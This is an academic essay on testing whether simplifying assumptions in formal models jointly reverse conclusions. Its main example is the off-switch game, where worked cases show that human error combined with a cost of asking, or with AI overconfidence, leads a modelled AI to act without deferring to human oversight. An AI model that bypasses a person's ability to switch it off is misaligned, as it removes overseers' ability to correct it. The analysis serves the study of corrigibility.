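# Testing Whether Simplifying Assumptions Jointly Reverse a Conclusion in Formal Models of AI Behaviour

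## What it means for simplifications to be harmless alone and harmful together

A formal model is a set of assumptions from which a conclusion follows by mathematics or computation. Some assumptions describe what the modeller wants to understand. Others are simplifications that the modeller knows are false but uses to keep the mathematics manageable. In Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in some regions, part of every shipment melts away in transit, so that the model doesn't need a separate transport industry. The usual way to test whether a conclusion depends on such false assumptions is to change one and see whether the conclusion still follows. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) uses that name for varying features of a model and checking which of its implications stay the same. Economists do this often because they can rarely tell in advance which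 of their idealisations are harmful, according to *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010).

A conclusion can hold when either of two false assumptions is dropped, yet fail when both are. So a modeller who checks each false assumption in turn, and finds the conclusion intact every time, cannot infer that the assumptions are harmless together. This can happen even in a small model of whether an AI would let a person switch it off.

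### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, which can stand for any AI system. The AI is considering one action and moves first. It can take the action immediately, bypassing the human (for example, by disabling its off switch). It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off. Waiting for the human's decision is called *deference*.

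Both players receive U, the value of the action to the human, if the action happens, and zero if it does not. They therefore have no conflict of interest. The human knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it.

Suppose now that the human is rational, meaning that she lets the action through when U is zero or more and presses the switch otherwise. An AI that waits then collects U whenever U is positive and zero whenever it is negative. An AI that does not wait must settle for the better of two fixed options, the average value of U or zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the advantage of waiting as

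Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E stands for the average over the AI's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead. Their theorem is that with a rational human Δ is never negative, and that it is strictly positive if the AI gives some probability to U being above zero and some to its being below. An AI facing a rational human never loses by deferring, however confident it is that the action is good.

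They compare this to a theorem about the value of information, which Neth (2025) states in I. J. Good's 1967 form in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Under Good's assumptions, which include that learning costs nothing, a decision-maker never expects to do worse by learning more before choosing. In the off-switch game, the human's answer is the information, since it reveals the sign of U. The result depends on this link between the answer and U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

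Real people's decisions are neither perfect nor random, and they take time to answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues addressed the first point in the same paper by analysing humans who make errors, for an AI whose beliefs follow a bell curve. They also listed other complications, such as a second human or a penalty to the AI for disabling the switch, and left the question of how these interact with the AI's incentives to future work.

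Much of that later work has changed one or two assumptions at a time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) lists several examples: Carey (2018) relaxed the assumption of an exactly shared payoff; *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) relaxed the use of a particular formula for human error; and *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxed the assumptions that there is a single round of play and that asking the human does not itself reduce the payoff. The 2025 paper drops the assumption that the human sees everything relevant, but still assumes that asking her does not reduce the payoff. Neth lets the human's signals mislead, but sets aside the ways in which learning might itself reduce the payoff. Each choice is sensible for a single paper, but even together the papers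 do not show what happens when the human errs and her time is also worth something.

### A version with two outcomes

That combination is easy to work out if the action is worth either +1, with probability p, or −1. Let the human block a good action with probability e and approve a bad one with the same probability. Let asking her reduce the payoff by c, whatever she answers.

Both additions come from the literature. Wängberg and colleagues model a person who picks the better option with a fixed probability. Freedman and Gleave imagine someone who mistakenly stops 10% of good plans, and they point out that each proposal takes a person time and effort while the AI is idle.

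The AI's three choices then have these expected values:

- switching itself off: 0
- acting at once: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- deferring: p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e − c = p − e − c

In the last line the first term is the gain from good actions that the human approves, and the second is the loss from bad ones that she approves by mistake. The products of p and e cancel. (The general formula of Wängberg and colleagues, with gains and losses set to 1 and the same error rate for good and bad actions, gives the same p − e before the cost of asking.) When p is at least one half, acting is at least as good as switching off, so deference has to beat acting. Its advantage is

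D = (p − e − c) − (2p − 1) = 1 − p − e − c.

If the human never errs and asking has no cost, the veto is worth 1 − p, the probability that the action is bad. The formula subtracts human error and the cost of asking from that value.

If p = 0.8, the human never errs, and an answer costs nothing, then deferring is worth 0.80 and acting is worth 0.60. We then add a human error rate of 0.12, an answer cost of 0.12, or both.

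| | Asking is free (c = 0) | Asking costs 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs (e = 0) | D = 0.20: the AI defers | D = 0.08: the AI defers |
| Human errs 12% of the time | D = 0.08: the AI defers | D = −0.04: the AI acts without asking |

A modeller who tries the error rate, resets it to zero and then tries the cost will see only three of the four cells, and the AI defers in all three. In the fourth cell, which includes both the error rate and the cost, the value of deferring falls to 0.56 while acting is still worth 0.60, so the AI acts without deferring.

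### The basic terms

A *simplification* is an assumption that the modeller knows or suspects is false of the thing modelled, but makes to keep the model simple or solvable. The table varies two simplifications, that the human never errs and that the answer costs nothing. A third, the restriction to two outcomes, stays in place throughout. The *baseline model*, in the top left cell, has all its simplifications in place. A *relaxation* replaces a simplification with a more realistic assumption, either wholly or to a stated degree. The degree matters because the AI still defers at an error rate of 0.12, but at 0.25 it would stop deferring even if the answer cost nothing. A *one-at-a-time test* relaxes each simplification separately, returning to the baseline model before relaxing the next. This is the procedure that filled three cells of the table and missed the fourth.

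The *conclusion* is the yes-or-no statement that the modeller uses the model to support, here "the AI lets the human decide". It holds when D is above zero. The *margin* is how far D can fall before the conclusion becomes false. In the baseline model the margin is 0.20, and each relaxation reduces it by 0.12.

A theorem of the form "deferring is never worse" doesn't specify how much better deferring is. Neth gives two examples in which an assistant, Rob, must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In the first, which comes from Stuart Russell, Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18, a margin of 8. In the second, the range is −10 to 90, so booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, a margin of 0.5. The theorem covers both cases, but Neth calculates that in the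 second Rob stops asking once Alice's signals mislead him more than about 1.2% of the time. The same calculation for the first example puts the limit near 31%. At any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident Rob will book without asking.

When the margin is as thin as Rob's second one, two very mild relaxations are enough to reverse the conclusion. If Alice's signals mislead 0.8% of the time, the margin shrinks to about 0.17. If instead the question carries a penalty of 0.3, on a scale where the booking is worth 40, the margin is 0.2. With both changes, Rob is better off booking by about 0.13. The effect of the relaxations depends on their size relative to the margin, and an error rate that looks negligible as a description of people may be large relative to that margin.

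Rob's case and the bottom right cell of the table are both a *joint reversal*: the conclusion survives each relaxation made alone and fails when several are made together. It is tempting to suppose that the two relaxations must then work on each other in some way, that human error somehow makes asking more expensive. They do nothing of the kind here. The usual measure is the *interaction*, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. For two relaxations and a quantity f it is

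f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither).

For D, this equals −0.04 − 0.08 − 0.08 + 0.20 = 0. Each relaxation lowers D by 0.12 whether or not the other is made, so together they lower it by 0.24, from 0.20 to −0.04.

The conclusion still reverses because it depends on whether D crosses a threshold, so a steady decline in D can reverse it suddenly. Scoring each cell 1 if the AI defers and 0 if it does not, the same formula gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The four cells therefore show an interaction in the verdict but not in the advantage. A modeller who finds no interaction in the advantage would be wrong to conclude that checking each simplification separately is enough.

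An interaction of zero is still useful because, when effects add, readers can predict the fourth cell from the other three. To do this, they need the modeller to publish the numbers for those three cells, not just report that the conclusion "continues to hold" under each change.

### Why separate checks do not settle the joint case

Suppose a model makes two simplifying assumptions, A and B, and all its other assumptions are kept fixed. One check shows that the conclusion holds without A as long as B is in place, and another shows that it holds without B as long as A is in place. Together, they show that the conclusion holds if at least one of A and B does, but not whether it holds when both are false. Because A and B are simplifications, the modeller already believes that both are false in the real world, so the untested case is the one that most resembles reality.

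A definition of a harmless simplification can leave unclear whether simplifications should be tested separately or together. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, quote a definition from Elgin and Sober, on which idealisations "are harmless if correcting them wouldn't make much difference" to the value that the model predicts. "Correcting them" might mean correcting each one alone or correcting all of them at once. In the two-outcome game, correcting each alone gives a change of 0.12, and correcting all of them gives a change of 0.24. The margin is 0.20, so only the joint correction reverses the conclusion. Knuuttila and Morgan also describe a procedure of Leszek Nowak's that avoids this ambiguity by removing all the idealising conditions and checking whether their joint influence stays below a set threshold. If the threshold is no larger than the margin, a model that passes keeps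 its conclusion when every simplification is removed.

Modellers have decent reasons to start by changing one assumption at a time. Simplifications exist because the full problem is hard, and Houkes and colleagues note that testing one kind of assumption generally means holding others fixed, or nothing can be derived. A single change is also easier to interpret, because if the conclusion then fails, that change must be responsible. And omitted factors can depend on one another, as Knuuttila and Morgan stress, so adding them back alters what was already in the model. Freedman and Gleave's remedy for human error creates a similar dependence. They propose asking only about small, simple steps that people can judge reliably, which means asking far more often. An AI designer who reduces human error, e, in this way raises the total cost of asking, and a test that varies either one while holding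 the other at zero will miss this trade-off.

Relaxing both assumptions together does not always reverse the conclusion. If p is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the margin in the two-outcome game doubles to 0.40, and the AI still defers, by 0.16, when both are relaxed. In economics, Kuorikoski and colleagues describe how Ottaviano and co-authors replaced two of Krugman's assumptions in the same model, that part of each shipment melts away in transit and that consumers' tastes follow a particular formula, and found that his main results still held. The logic is easier than two practical questions: how often a published model is like the p = 0.8 case, where the conclusion reverses, and how its author could find out without solving every combination of assumptions.

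## Listing the assumptions and stating the conclusion so that a reversal can be seen

A joint test can only cover assumptions that the modeller has written down, and it can only reveal a reversal if the conclusion is specific enough to be shown false. Before any test, the modeller therefore lists the model's simplifications, gives a realistic replacement for each, and states the conclusion and the margin by which it holds.

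### What an assumption claims

Many economists took Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on method to mean that false assumptions do not matter if a theory predicts well. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to separate three kinds of assumption. A *negligibility* assumption states that some factor has a negligible effect on the thing under study. A *domain* assumption states where the theory applies. A *heuristic* assumption makes the theory easier to develop, and the theorist typically means to drop it later.

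The same sentence can serve as any of the three. The philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, uses the example "the economy is closed", meaning that exports and imports are zero. Hardly any economy is closed, but an economist who writes this may mean that trade has little effect on the inflation rate she wants to predict, which is likelier to be true of the United States than of Finland. She may instead mean that her model applies only to countries with little trade, or she may intend to add trade in a later chapter.

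In *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, Hindriks (2005) added a fourth kind, the *tractability* assumption, which a modeller makes because the problem is too hard to solve without it. This reason doesn't establish whether the omitted factor matters. As Mäki points out, a factor left out to ease the mathematics may also turn out to be negligible, and then there may be no reason to put it back. In *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, Hindriks (2006) separated the assumption that a factor is absent or has no effect from the further assumption that explains why the modeller made it. An inventory should record both. If a model assumes that answers cost nothing because the real cost is too small to matter, somebody can check that claim, but if the reason is that the algebra is easier, the size of the cost is left open.

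How a modeller relaxes an assumption depends on what kind it is. To relax a negligibility assumption, the modeller puts the factor back at a realistic size and compares the results. Friedman himself held that such a comparison was the only way to know whether a factor matters, in a passage that Mäki quotes in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*. To relax a domain assumption, the modeller applies the model to cases its author never intended it to cover. If the conclusion fails there, the original claim stands, but it covers less than a reader may have hoped. For example, results from an off-switch game restricted to people who answer instantly can't be assumed to hold for a busy supervisor. To relax a first-step assumption, the modeller carries out the promised replacement, and until that happens the promise does little to justify the assumption.

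Tractability assumptions are the most awkward to replace, because replacing them removes what made the model solvable. The modeller may have to compute results numerically or use another false assumption that keeps the model solvable. The change can also affect other parts of the model. In Krugman's model, the assumption that shipments melt in transit also keeps the demand formula simple, and that formula may no longer hold with a different transport cost. Knuuttila and Morgan argue more generally that idealisations are not easy to reverse.

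### Finding the assumptions that nobody stated

Some simplifications never appear in the text. Mäki contrasts explicit idealisations, such as a closed economy, with silent omissions, such as people's concern for fairness. Readers can easily miss an omission, whereas an explicit falsehood invites objections. The full list of assumptions is often longer than it looks. Johann Heinrich von Thünen's nineteenth-century model of farming around a town is usually summarised as assuming flat land, uniform soil, a single town and rational farmers. In *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, Mäki (2020) lists fifteen assumptions, including that there are no navigable rivers and no contact with the outside world.

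One way to find unstated assumptions is to check what each step of the proof requires. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues value waiting at E[π(U) · U]. Using the same U for both players presumes that they want the same thing. Letting the human's response π depend on U alone presumes that she knows U. Subtracting nothing for the time she takes presumes that waiting for her answer loses no value. The proof then assumes that she is rational. Finally, comparing waiting with max{E[U], 0} presumes that the AI picks the option with the highest expected value and that its only alternatives to waiting are acting and switching itself off. The model also sets the AI's beliefs equal to the true distribution of U. The proof never uses this assumption, but it still belongs on the list because it may matter once other assumptions are dropped.

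A second method is to look for quantities fixed at zero, one or infinity. Mäki observes that idealisations often take such extreme values. In the off-switch game, asking reduces payoffs by zero, and disabling the switch reduces the AI's payoff by zero. There is one human, one AI and one round. Nothing in the game limits the human's patience or the AI's computing time, so both are in effect infinite. Some zeros are harmless, such as the value of zero for the outcome "switched off", which only fixes the scale. But the game assigns that same value whether the AI switches itself off or the human does it, which assumes that it makes no difference to the human who does it.

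It also helps to list what the agents cannot do in the model. The AI cannot learn about U from anyone but the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, since an AI with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide. The AI also cannot describe its plan misleadingly. The human cannot ask a question, postpone her answer or stop an action that has already begun.

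### An inventory of the off-switch game

The table lists nine simplifications and omits the forbidden moves. Its last column shows whether the modeller must also relax another simplification before a replacement makes sense or can have any effect.

| Simplification | Replacement | Evidence that could set its size | Needs another entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human never errs | She gives the wrong answer at a rate e | Her answers in past cases with known outcomes | No |
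| Her answer is free | Asking lowers the payoff by c | Minutes per answer, set against the value of the action | No |
| One round | A series of requests | Requests per day in the intended use | No |
| One human | Several people can press the switch | The organisation's rules on who may intervene | Yes: the people must differ in aims, knowledge or accuracy |
| One AI | Several AIs act in the same setting | The number that run side by side | Yes, unless one AI's action changes the value of another's |
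| Shared payoffs | The AI's payoff differs from hers by a stated amount | How often its ranking of options departs from hers | No |
| The human knows all that the AI knows | She sees only part of what bears on U | The share of relevant facts in a typical request | No |
| The AI maximises expected utility | It sometimes picks an option that it rates lower | How often it does so in trials | No |
| The AI's beliefs are correct | Its probability p is off by a stated amount | Its past forecasts, set against outcomes | Yes: human error or a cost of asking |

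The third column describes evidence to collect, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give no measured values for any of these. Freedman and Gleave's human, who wrongly stops 10% of good plans, is also an illustration rather than a measurement. Where a modeller has no data, the honest entry is a range marked as a guess.

The size of each relaxation also has to be stated in the model's own units. In the two-outcome game of the previous section, a good action is worth 1. If a good action saves someone 25 minutes and answering the AI takes her three minutes, then c is 3/25, or 0.12. If the action saves her five hours, c is only 0.01. "A few minutes of someone's time" could therefore be a large relaxation or a trivial one.

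The entries can overlap. A person who reasons perfectly but sees half the facts will approve some bad actions, and these will count as errors in her record on past cases. A modeller who estimates e from that record and also restricts what the person sees counts some of those errors twice.

The "yes" entries need particular care, because they will always pass a one-at-a-time test. Two people who share the payoff, know U and never err will press the switch in the same cases, so adding a second person changes nothing. When the human never errs and getting her answer doesn't reduce the payoff, the AI defers at any p below 1, however wrong p is. Passing such a test is no evidence that the assumption is harmless in a more realistic model.

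### Stating the conclusion and its margin

The modeller should state the conclusion once as a sentence that is either true or false and once as a quantity with a threshold. For the two-outcome game, the sentence might be "An AI that gives the action an 80% chance of being good waits for the human's answer." The quantity is D, the advantage of waiting, with a threshold of zero and a baseline margin of 0.20. The sentence specifies the AI's beliefs because the margin depends on them.

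Looser wording can hide a reversal. Suppose the human errs 12% of the time and asking reduces the payoff by 0.12, the combination in which the AI acts without asking. Before that reduction, her answers still improve on acting at once by 1 − 0.8 − 0.12 = 0.08, where the 0.12 is her error rate. An author could therefore write that the AI still "has an incentive to defer", which is true in one sense, even though the incentive is smaller than the reduction from asking and the AI does not defer.

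The range of beliefs that a conclusion covers matters as much:

- "For some p, the AI defers" has a margin of 0.50, which it reaches at p = 0.5. It survives both relaxations, with 0.26 to spare.
- "At p = 0.8, the AI defers" has a margin of 0.20. It survives each relaxation alone and fails under both.
- "The AI always defers", meaning at every p strictly between 0 and 1, has no margin at all, because the advantage shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Either relaxation defeats it alone.

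"The AI has an incentive to defer" could mean the first or the second of these, and a hurried reader may take it to mean the third. Only the second gives a joint reversal. Two people could therefore run identical calculations and disagree about whether a joint reversal had occurred, because they had different versions of the conclusion in mind.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive as a net quantity, the difference between waiting and the next best option. Their summary is looser: the AI has a positive incentive to leave its switch alone "provided H is not too irrational", where H is the human. For an AI whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they also show exactly how irrational is too irrational. The advantage of waiting is

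Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how quickly the human's probability of approving rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules what the AI would have done on its own best guess. The first term is what the AI gains because the human's answers follow U. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. Waiting is the best choice when the first term is larger.

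The formula gives a margin for any such belief. If the human is rational and the belief has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, Δ is about 0.083. Raising the mean to 2 lowers Δ to about 0.0085. If asking reduced the payoff by 0.01, an AI with the first belief would still wait, but an AI with the second would act.

If the AI's beliefs can be wrong, the modeller must also decide whether the conclusion is about what the AI does or what would be best for the human. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being good, the AI believes the chance is 90%, the human errs 12% of the time, and waiting for the human carries no penalty in itself. The AI calculates that waiting is worse than acting by 0.02, but waiting is actually better by 0.08. The AI therefore does not defer, even though deferring would be better for the human.

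### Why "crucial" is a risky label for a single assumption

In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Robert Solow called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and wrote that such assumptions should be reasonably realistic. He was criticising the Harrod-Domar model, in which a growing economy balances on a knife-edge between rising unemployment and prolonged inflation. Solow traced the knife-edge to the assumption that production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions.

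For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that people save 12% of output and each unit of yearly output needs four units of capital. If all capital is in use, it grows by 12/4, or 3%, a year. If the labour force grows by 4%, some workers have no machines to use, and if it grows by 2%, some machines stand idle. Workers and machines are both fully employed only if the labour force also grows by 3%. Solow kept the other Harrod-Domar assumptions but let firms substitute capital for labour. With a standard formula for production, capital per unit of output then settles at the savings rate divided by the growth rate of labour, which is 3 when labour grows by 4% and 6 when it grows by 2%. This adjustment removes the knife-edge, since workers and machines can be fully employed at either growth rate.

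Solow showed that the conclusion needed a particular assumption by dropping that assumption alone. If the conclusion survives such a test, however, the assumption is shown to be not crucial only *while the others stay in place*. In the two-outcome game at p = 0.8, giving answers a cost of 0.12 changes the conclusion only if the human can also err. A list that marks the assumption of free answers "not crucial" without stating this condition will mislead anyone who also allows for human error.

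"Sensitively" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the quantity changes quickly or that the verdict changes. When the human starts to err, the cost of asking still lowers D by the same amount, but the verdict becomes more sensitive to that cost.

Solow also warned in a footnote that transport costs were a negligible complication in David Ricardo's theory of trade but vital in von Thünen's model. Whether an assumption is negligible therefore depends on the model and the conclusion it is used for. In *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, Mäki (2000) added a "joint negligibility" assumption to Musgrave's list. The name most naturally means that several factors are negligible together, which is the claim a modeller needs before leaving them all out. In the two-outcome game at p = 0.8, this means that e and c add up to less than 0.20.

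### Fixing the list before seeing the results

Musgrave conjectured that assumptions change kind under criticism. A theorist first claims that a factor is negligible. When critics show that it isn't, the theorist says that the theory only covers cases without it, and later that the assumption was just a first step. Musgrave warned that these changes will pass unnoticed unless people keep the kinds apart. This could happen to the assumption that answers are free in the off-switch game. Each retreat might be reasonable on its own, but if a modeller can make all of them after the fact, no test can refute the conclusion. Writing down the kind of each assumption beforehand makes any later change visible.

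The same goes for sizes and wording. A modeller who sees that D is −0.04 may decide that an error rate of 0.07 is more realistic than 0.12, which brings D back to 0.01. A critic can just as easily choose sizes that lower D. The wording of the conclusion may also change from "the AI defers" to "the AI has an incentive to defer". These changes don't require bad faith, because the sizes are based on so little measurement that there is nearly always a respectable argument for a slightly different one.

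Solving a harder version of the model often reveals an assumption that nobody had noticed. Even though the list was fixed early, the modeller can add the new assumption with a note that it came later, and leave the original entries, sizes and conclusion unchanged so that readers can judge the first result by the terms set for it.

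## Checking for effects that add up, multiply or cancel

A modeller who has relaxed each simplification separately has a baseline margin and one number for each relaxation. Solving the model with everything relaxed may be hard, so it helps to work out first what those numbers imply about the joint result. If the separate effects are additive, their sum plus the baseline margin is exactly the joint margin. If they multiply, this sum can be wrong. If they push in opposite directions, a relaxation that reverses the conclusion on its own may not reverse it when combined with another.

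### Adding up the separate effects

The quick check uses only results from the one-at-a-time test. For each relaxation, the modeller subtracts the baseline value of the quantity behind the conclusion from its value with only that relaxation in place. She then adds up these differences. If the total is a fall larger than the margin, she should expect a joint reversal. In the off-switch game with equal stakes, where the check is exact, the two relaxations each lower the quantity by 0.12, and the total fall of 0.24 exceeds the margin of 0.20.

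The check is most useful when the list of relaxations is long. Suppose the margin is 0.20 and three relaxations lower the quantity by 0.08, 0.08 and 0.06. A modeller who tested each one alone and then every pair would find that the conclusion holds, because any two lower the quantity by at most 0.16. All three together lower it by 0.22, and the conclusion fails. With ten relaxations of equal size, the conclusion fails if each lowers the quantity by just over a tenth of the margin. A long appendix of passed checks on single relaxations is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless each effect is small compared with the margin divided by the number of checks.

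Some relaxations raise the quantity, so the effects have to be added with their signs. If a fourth relaxation raises it by 0.05, the predicted value with all four in place is 0.20 − 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.03, and the conclusion holds again, but only if the helpful complication is present. It makes sense to work out two totals. The total of all the effects predicts the result when everything is relaxed, and the total of the harmful effects alone predicts the worst combination. If the harmful total is smaller than the margin, no combination reverses the conclusion, as long as the effects add. This second total matters most when the modeller doubts that the helpful complication is present in every case she cares about.

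All the differences must be measured from the same baseline. An author who takes one effect from her own model and another from someone else's paper may be adding numbers from different games. Even if the effects are the same size in both games, the margins may differ.

### When effects multiply

The check was exact in that game because a good action gained as much as a bad one lost. Real actions are rarely so balanced. Repairing a machine early might save three days of downtime if the repair is needed and waste one day if it isn't. Let the action be worth +3 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and let the human give the wrong answer at a rate e, whichever kind of action it is. Asking her is free. The AI's three options are then worth:

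- switching itself off: 0
- acting at once: 3p − (1 − p)
- deferring: 3p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e

Acting is better than switching off whenever p is above one quarter, so deference again has to beat acting. Subtracting the second line from the third gives its advantage:

D = (1 − p)(1 − e) − 3pe.

The first term is the loss the human prevents by stopping bad actions, and the second is the gain she gives up by stopping good ones.

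In the baseline model, the action has a 60% chance of being good, the AI knows this, and the human never errs. The conclusion is that an AI considering an action with a 60% chance of being good waits for the human's answer, and the margin is 0.40. One relaxation lets the human err 10% of the time. The other makes the AI overconfident, so it puts the chance at 76%. D depends on the AI's own estimate because the conclusion is about what the AI does.

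| | AI's estimate is right (p = 0.60) | AI is overconfident (p = 0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs (e = 0) | D = 0.40: the AI defers | D = 0.24: the AI defers |
| Human errs 10% of the time | D = 0.18: the AI defers | D = −0.012: the AI acts without asking |

The separate falls are 0.22 and 0.16. They add up to 0.38, which is less than the margin, so the quick check predicts that D will be 0.02 and that the AI will still defer. In fact D is −0.012 and the AI acts. The interaction is

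−0.012 − 0.18 − 0.24 + 0.40 = −0.032,

which is more than enough to use up the 0.02 that the check left over.

Multiplying out the formula shows where the interaction comes from:

D = 1 − p − e − 2pe.

Without the last term, the effects of p and e would add. The last term contains their product, so raising p by 0.16 and e by 0.10 together lowers D by an extra 2 × 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.032. This happens because the human forfeits 3 by blocking a good action but loses 1 by approving a bad one. The surer the AI is that the action is good, the more it expects her mistakes to be blocking good actions. The loss it expects from a 10% error rate is 0.22 when p is 0.60 and 0.252 when p is 0.76.

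The interaction can also go the other way. If a good action gains G and a bad one loses L, the product term is −(G − L)pe, which is zero when the stakes are equal and positive when the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. With a gain of 1, a loss of 3 and a baseline p of 0.80, the margin D is 0.60. A human error rate of 12% alone lowers D to 0.432, and an overconfident p of 0.95 alone lowers it to 0.15. The quick check of adding the two falls predicts a reversal, with D at −0.018, but the true joint value is +0.018 and the AI still defers.

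The check is more reliable when the relaxations are small, because the product of two relaxations shrinks faster than either one. In the game with a gain of 3, halving both relaxations (to an error rate of 5% and an estimate of 68%) halves the separate effects to 0.11 and 0.08 but cuts the interaction to a quarter, 0.008. D is then 0.202, far from the threshold. The check is most likely to fail when the sum of the separate effects is close to the margin, whether above or below it. In the failed example, the sum was 95% of the margin. When the sum is this close, it is worth solving the one joint case and looking through the formula for places where two relaxed quantities are multiplied together.

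Sometimes the model's structure makes multiplying the effects a better guess than adding them. Suppose one relaxation halves a quantity and another cuts it by 40%, and each cut applies to what the other leaves. Together they leave 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of the original quantity, whereas adding the cuts would predict 10%. The modeller should choose the rule based on how the relaxed quantities enter the model, before she knows which rule favours her conclusion.

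### Two frictions in a model of monetary policy

Farhi and Werning (2019), in *Monetary Policy, Bounded Rationality, and Incomplete Markets*, found a joint effect that neither rule would have predicted in a model of how interest rates affect the economy. They started from the New Keynesian model, a standard tool for studying monetary policy, in which prices adjust slowly, so the central bank's interest rate affects how much people spend and produce. Central banks often announce rates in advance, which is called forward guidance. In the basic version of the model, a rate cut promised for several years ahead raises output today by as much as a cut made today. Economists call this the forward guidance puzzle because real announcements seem to have much weaker effects, although Farhi and Werning concede that the word "puzzle" is somewhat subjective, since the real effect is hard to measure.

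Farhi and Werning relaxed two assumptions of the basic model. The first is *complete markets*, under which people can insure themselves against any personal loss of income and borrow freely against future earnings. They replaced this with incomplete markets, in which people cannot insure against such losses and sometimes reach a borrowing limit. The second is *rational expectations*, under which people correctly foresee how the whole economy will respond to an announcement. They replaced this with *level-k* reasoning, in which people think through others' responses for only k rounds. At level 1, people know the new path of interest rates but expect total income to be what it would have been without the announcement. At level 2, they expect the income that level-1 people would bring about, and so on. As k grows, level-k reasoning approaches rational expectations.

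In their simplest version with borrowing limits, prices are fixed and people own no assets to sell when they can't borrow, so the effects have short formulas. Under rational expectations, a cut promised τ years ahead has the same effect as an immediate cut, with or without borrowing limits. At level 1, the promised cut has e^(−rτ) times the effect of an immediate cut with complete markets, and e^(−(r + λ)τ) times the effect with borrowing limits, where r is the interest rate and λ is the yearly rate at which a person hits the limit. The table uses r = 2% and λ = 15%, the values in Farhi and Werning's four-year example.

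| When the cut takes effect | Neither friction | Borrowing limits alone | Level-1 reasoning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In 1 year | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| In 4 years | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| In 8 years | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.26 |

At four years, borrowing limits alone change nothing and level-1 reasoning alone lowers the result by 8%. Adding or multiplying these effects gives a prediction of 0.92 with both in place. The actual figure is about 0.5, so the interaction is roughly −0.4, several times the size of the level-1 effect.

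Farhi and Werning explain this by splitting the response to a promised interest-rate cut into two parts. The direct part is how people would respond if they expected their incomes to stay the same. The indirect part arises because each person expects others to spend more, and therefore expects to earn more. With complete markets and rational expectations, the direct part at four years is 0.92 and the indirect part is 0.08. Borrowing limits reduce the direct part to 0.51, because people who may soon be unable to borrow have less reason to act on a distant interest rate. But these people also spend more of any extra income, which raises the indirect part to 0.49 and keeps the total at 1. Level-1 reasoning removes the indirect part, so the total falls only to 0.92 with complete markets but to 0.51 with borrowing limits.

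The gap between the separate and joint effects depends on the interest rate. At 5%, level-1 reasoning alone halves the effect of a rate cut for every 14 years the cut is delayed, and adding a 10% yearly chance of hitting the borrowing limit shortens this to 5 years. At 1%, the halving times are 69 years and 6 years. Farhi and Werning also simulated a fuller model in which people save as a precaution against losing income and about 15% of them are at their borrowing limit. In that model, a cut four years away again had about half the effect of an immediate one.

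The effect weakens greatly but keeps its sign, since a promised cut raises output today in every cell of the table. The two frictions therefore don't jointly reverse the conclusion that promised rate cuts raise output. They do jointly reverse the conclusion that a cut promised for four years ahead has at least three quarters of the effect of a cut made now, which holds under each friction alone but fails under both. Farhi and Werning set no such threshold, and their result matters to them because of its size.

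The interaction also depends on assumptions outside the two frictions. Borrowing limits have no effect alone because Farhi and Werning deliberately chose a neutral case, so that any difference would come from the combination. If people's income risk rose in recessions, for instance, borrowing limits alone would make promised cuts more powerful. If people owned plenty of assets they could easily sell, the interaction would vanish, because they would have less need to borrow.

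The result also depends on the number of rounds of reasoning. By the same formulas, the joint effect at four years rises from 0.51 at level 1 to 0.85 at level 2 and 0.97 at level 3. Outcomes in the fuller simulation were also close to rational expectations from level 2 upwards. Farhi and Werning defend low levels by citing laboratory games, where almost all estimates of k fall between 0 and 3, and they argue that an economy is harder to think through than those games. That is plausible, but levels 2 and 3 are also within the laboratory range, and at those levels the combination changes the result much less. The case is good evidence that two mild relaxations can have a strong joint effect, but weaker evidence that this particular pair explains how people respond to central banks.

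In an earlier version of the paper, Farhi and Werning (2017) drew the general lesson that "it is not always enough to investigate one deviation at a time" from a standard model.

### When errors cancel

Every combination so far has been at least as damaging as its worst member, but a combination can also be less damaging than that. Economists have known about a version of this since Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published "The General Theory of Second Best" in 1956. An economy reaches its best possible outcome only if a set of conditions holds, for example that every good sells at the cost of producing one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster argued that when one condition can't be met, meeting all the others is generally not the next best option.

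The idea came out of discussions at the London School of Economics, which Gradoz (2025) reconstructs from the participants' recollections in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*. Lipsey had noticed that economists working on separate problems were "all discovering the same theorem" in different forms. Lancaster worked out a general proof, apparently in some haste. The published article had mistakes in its proofs, and both men later reprinted a corrected version.

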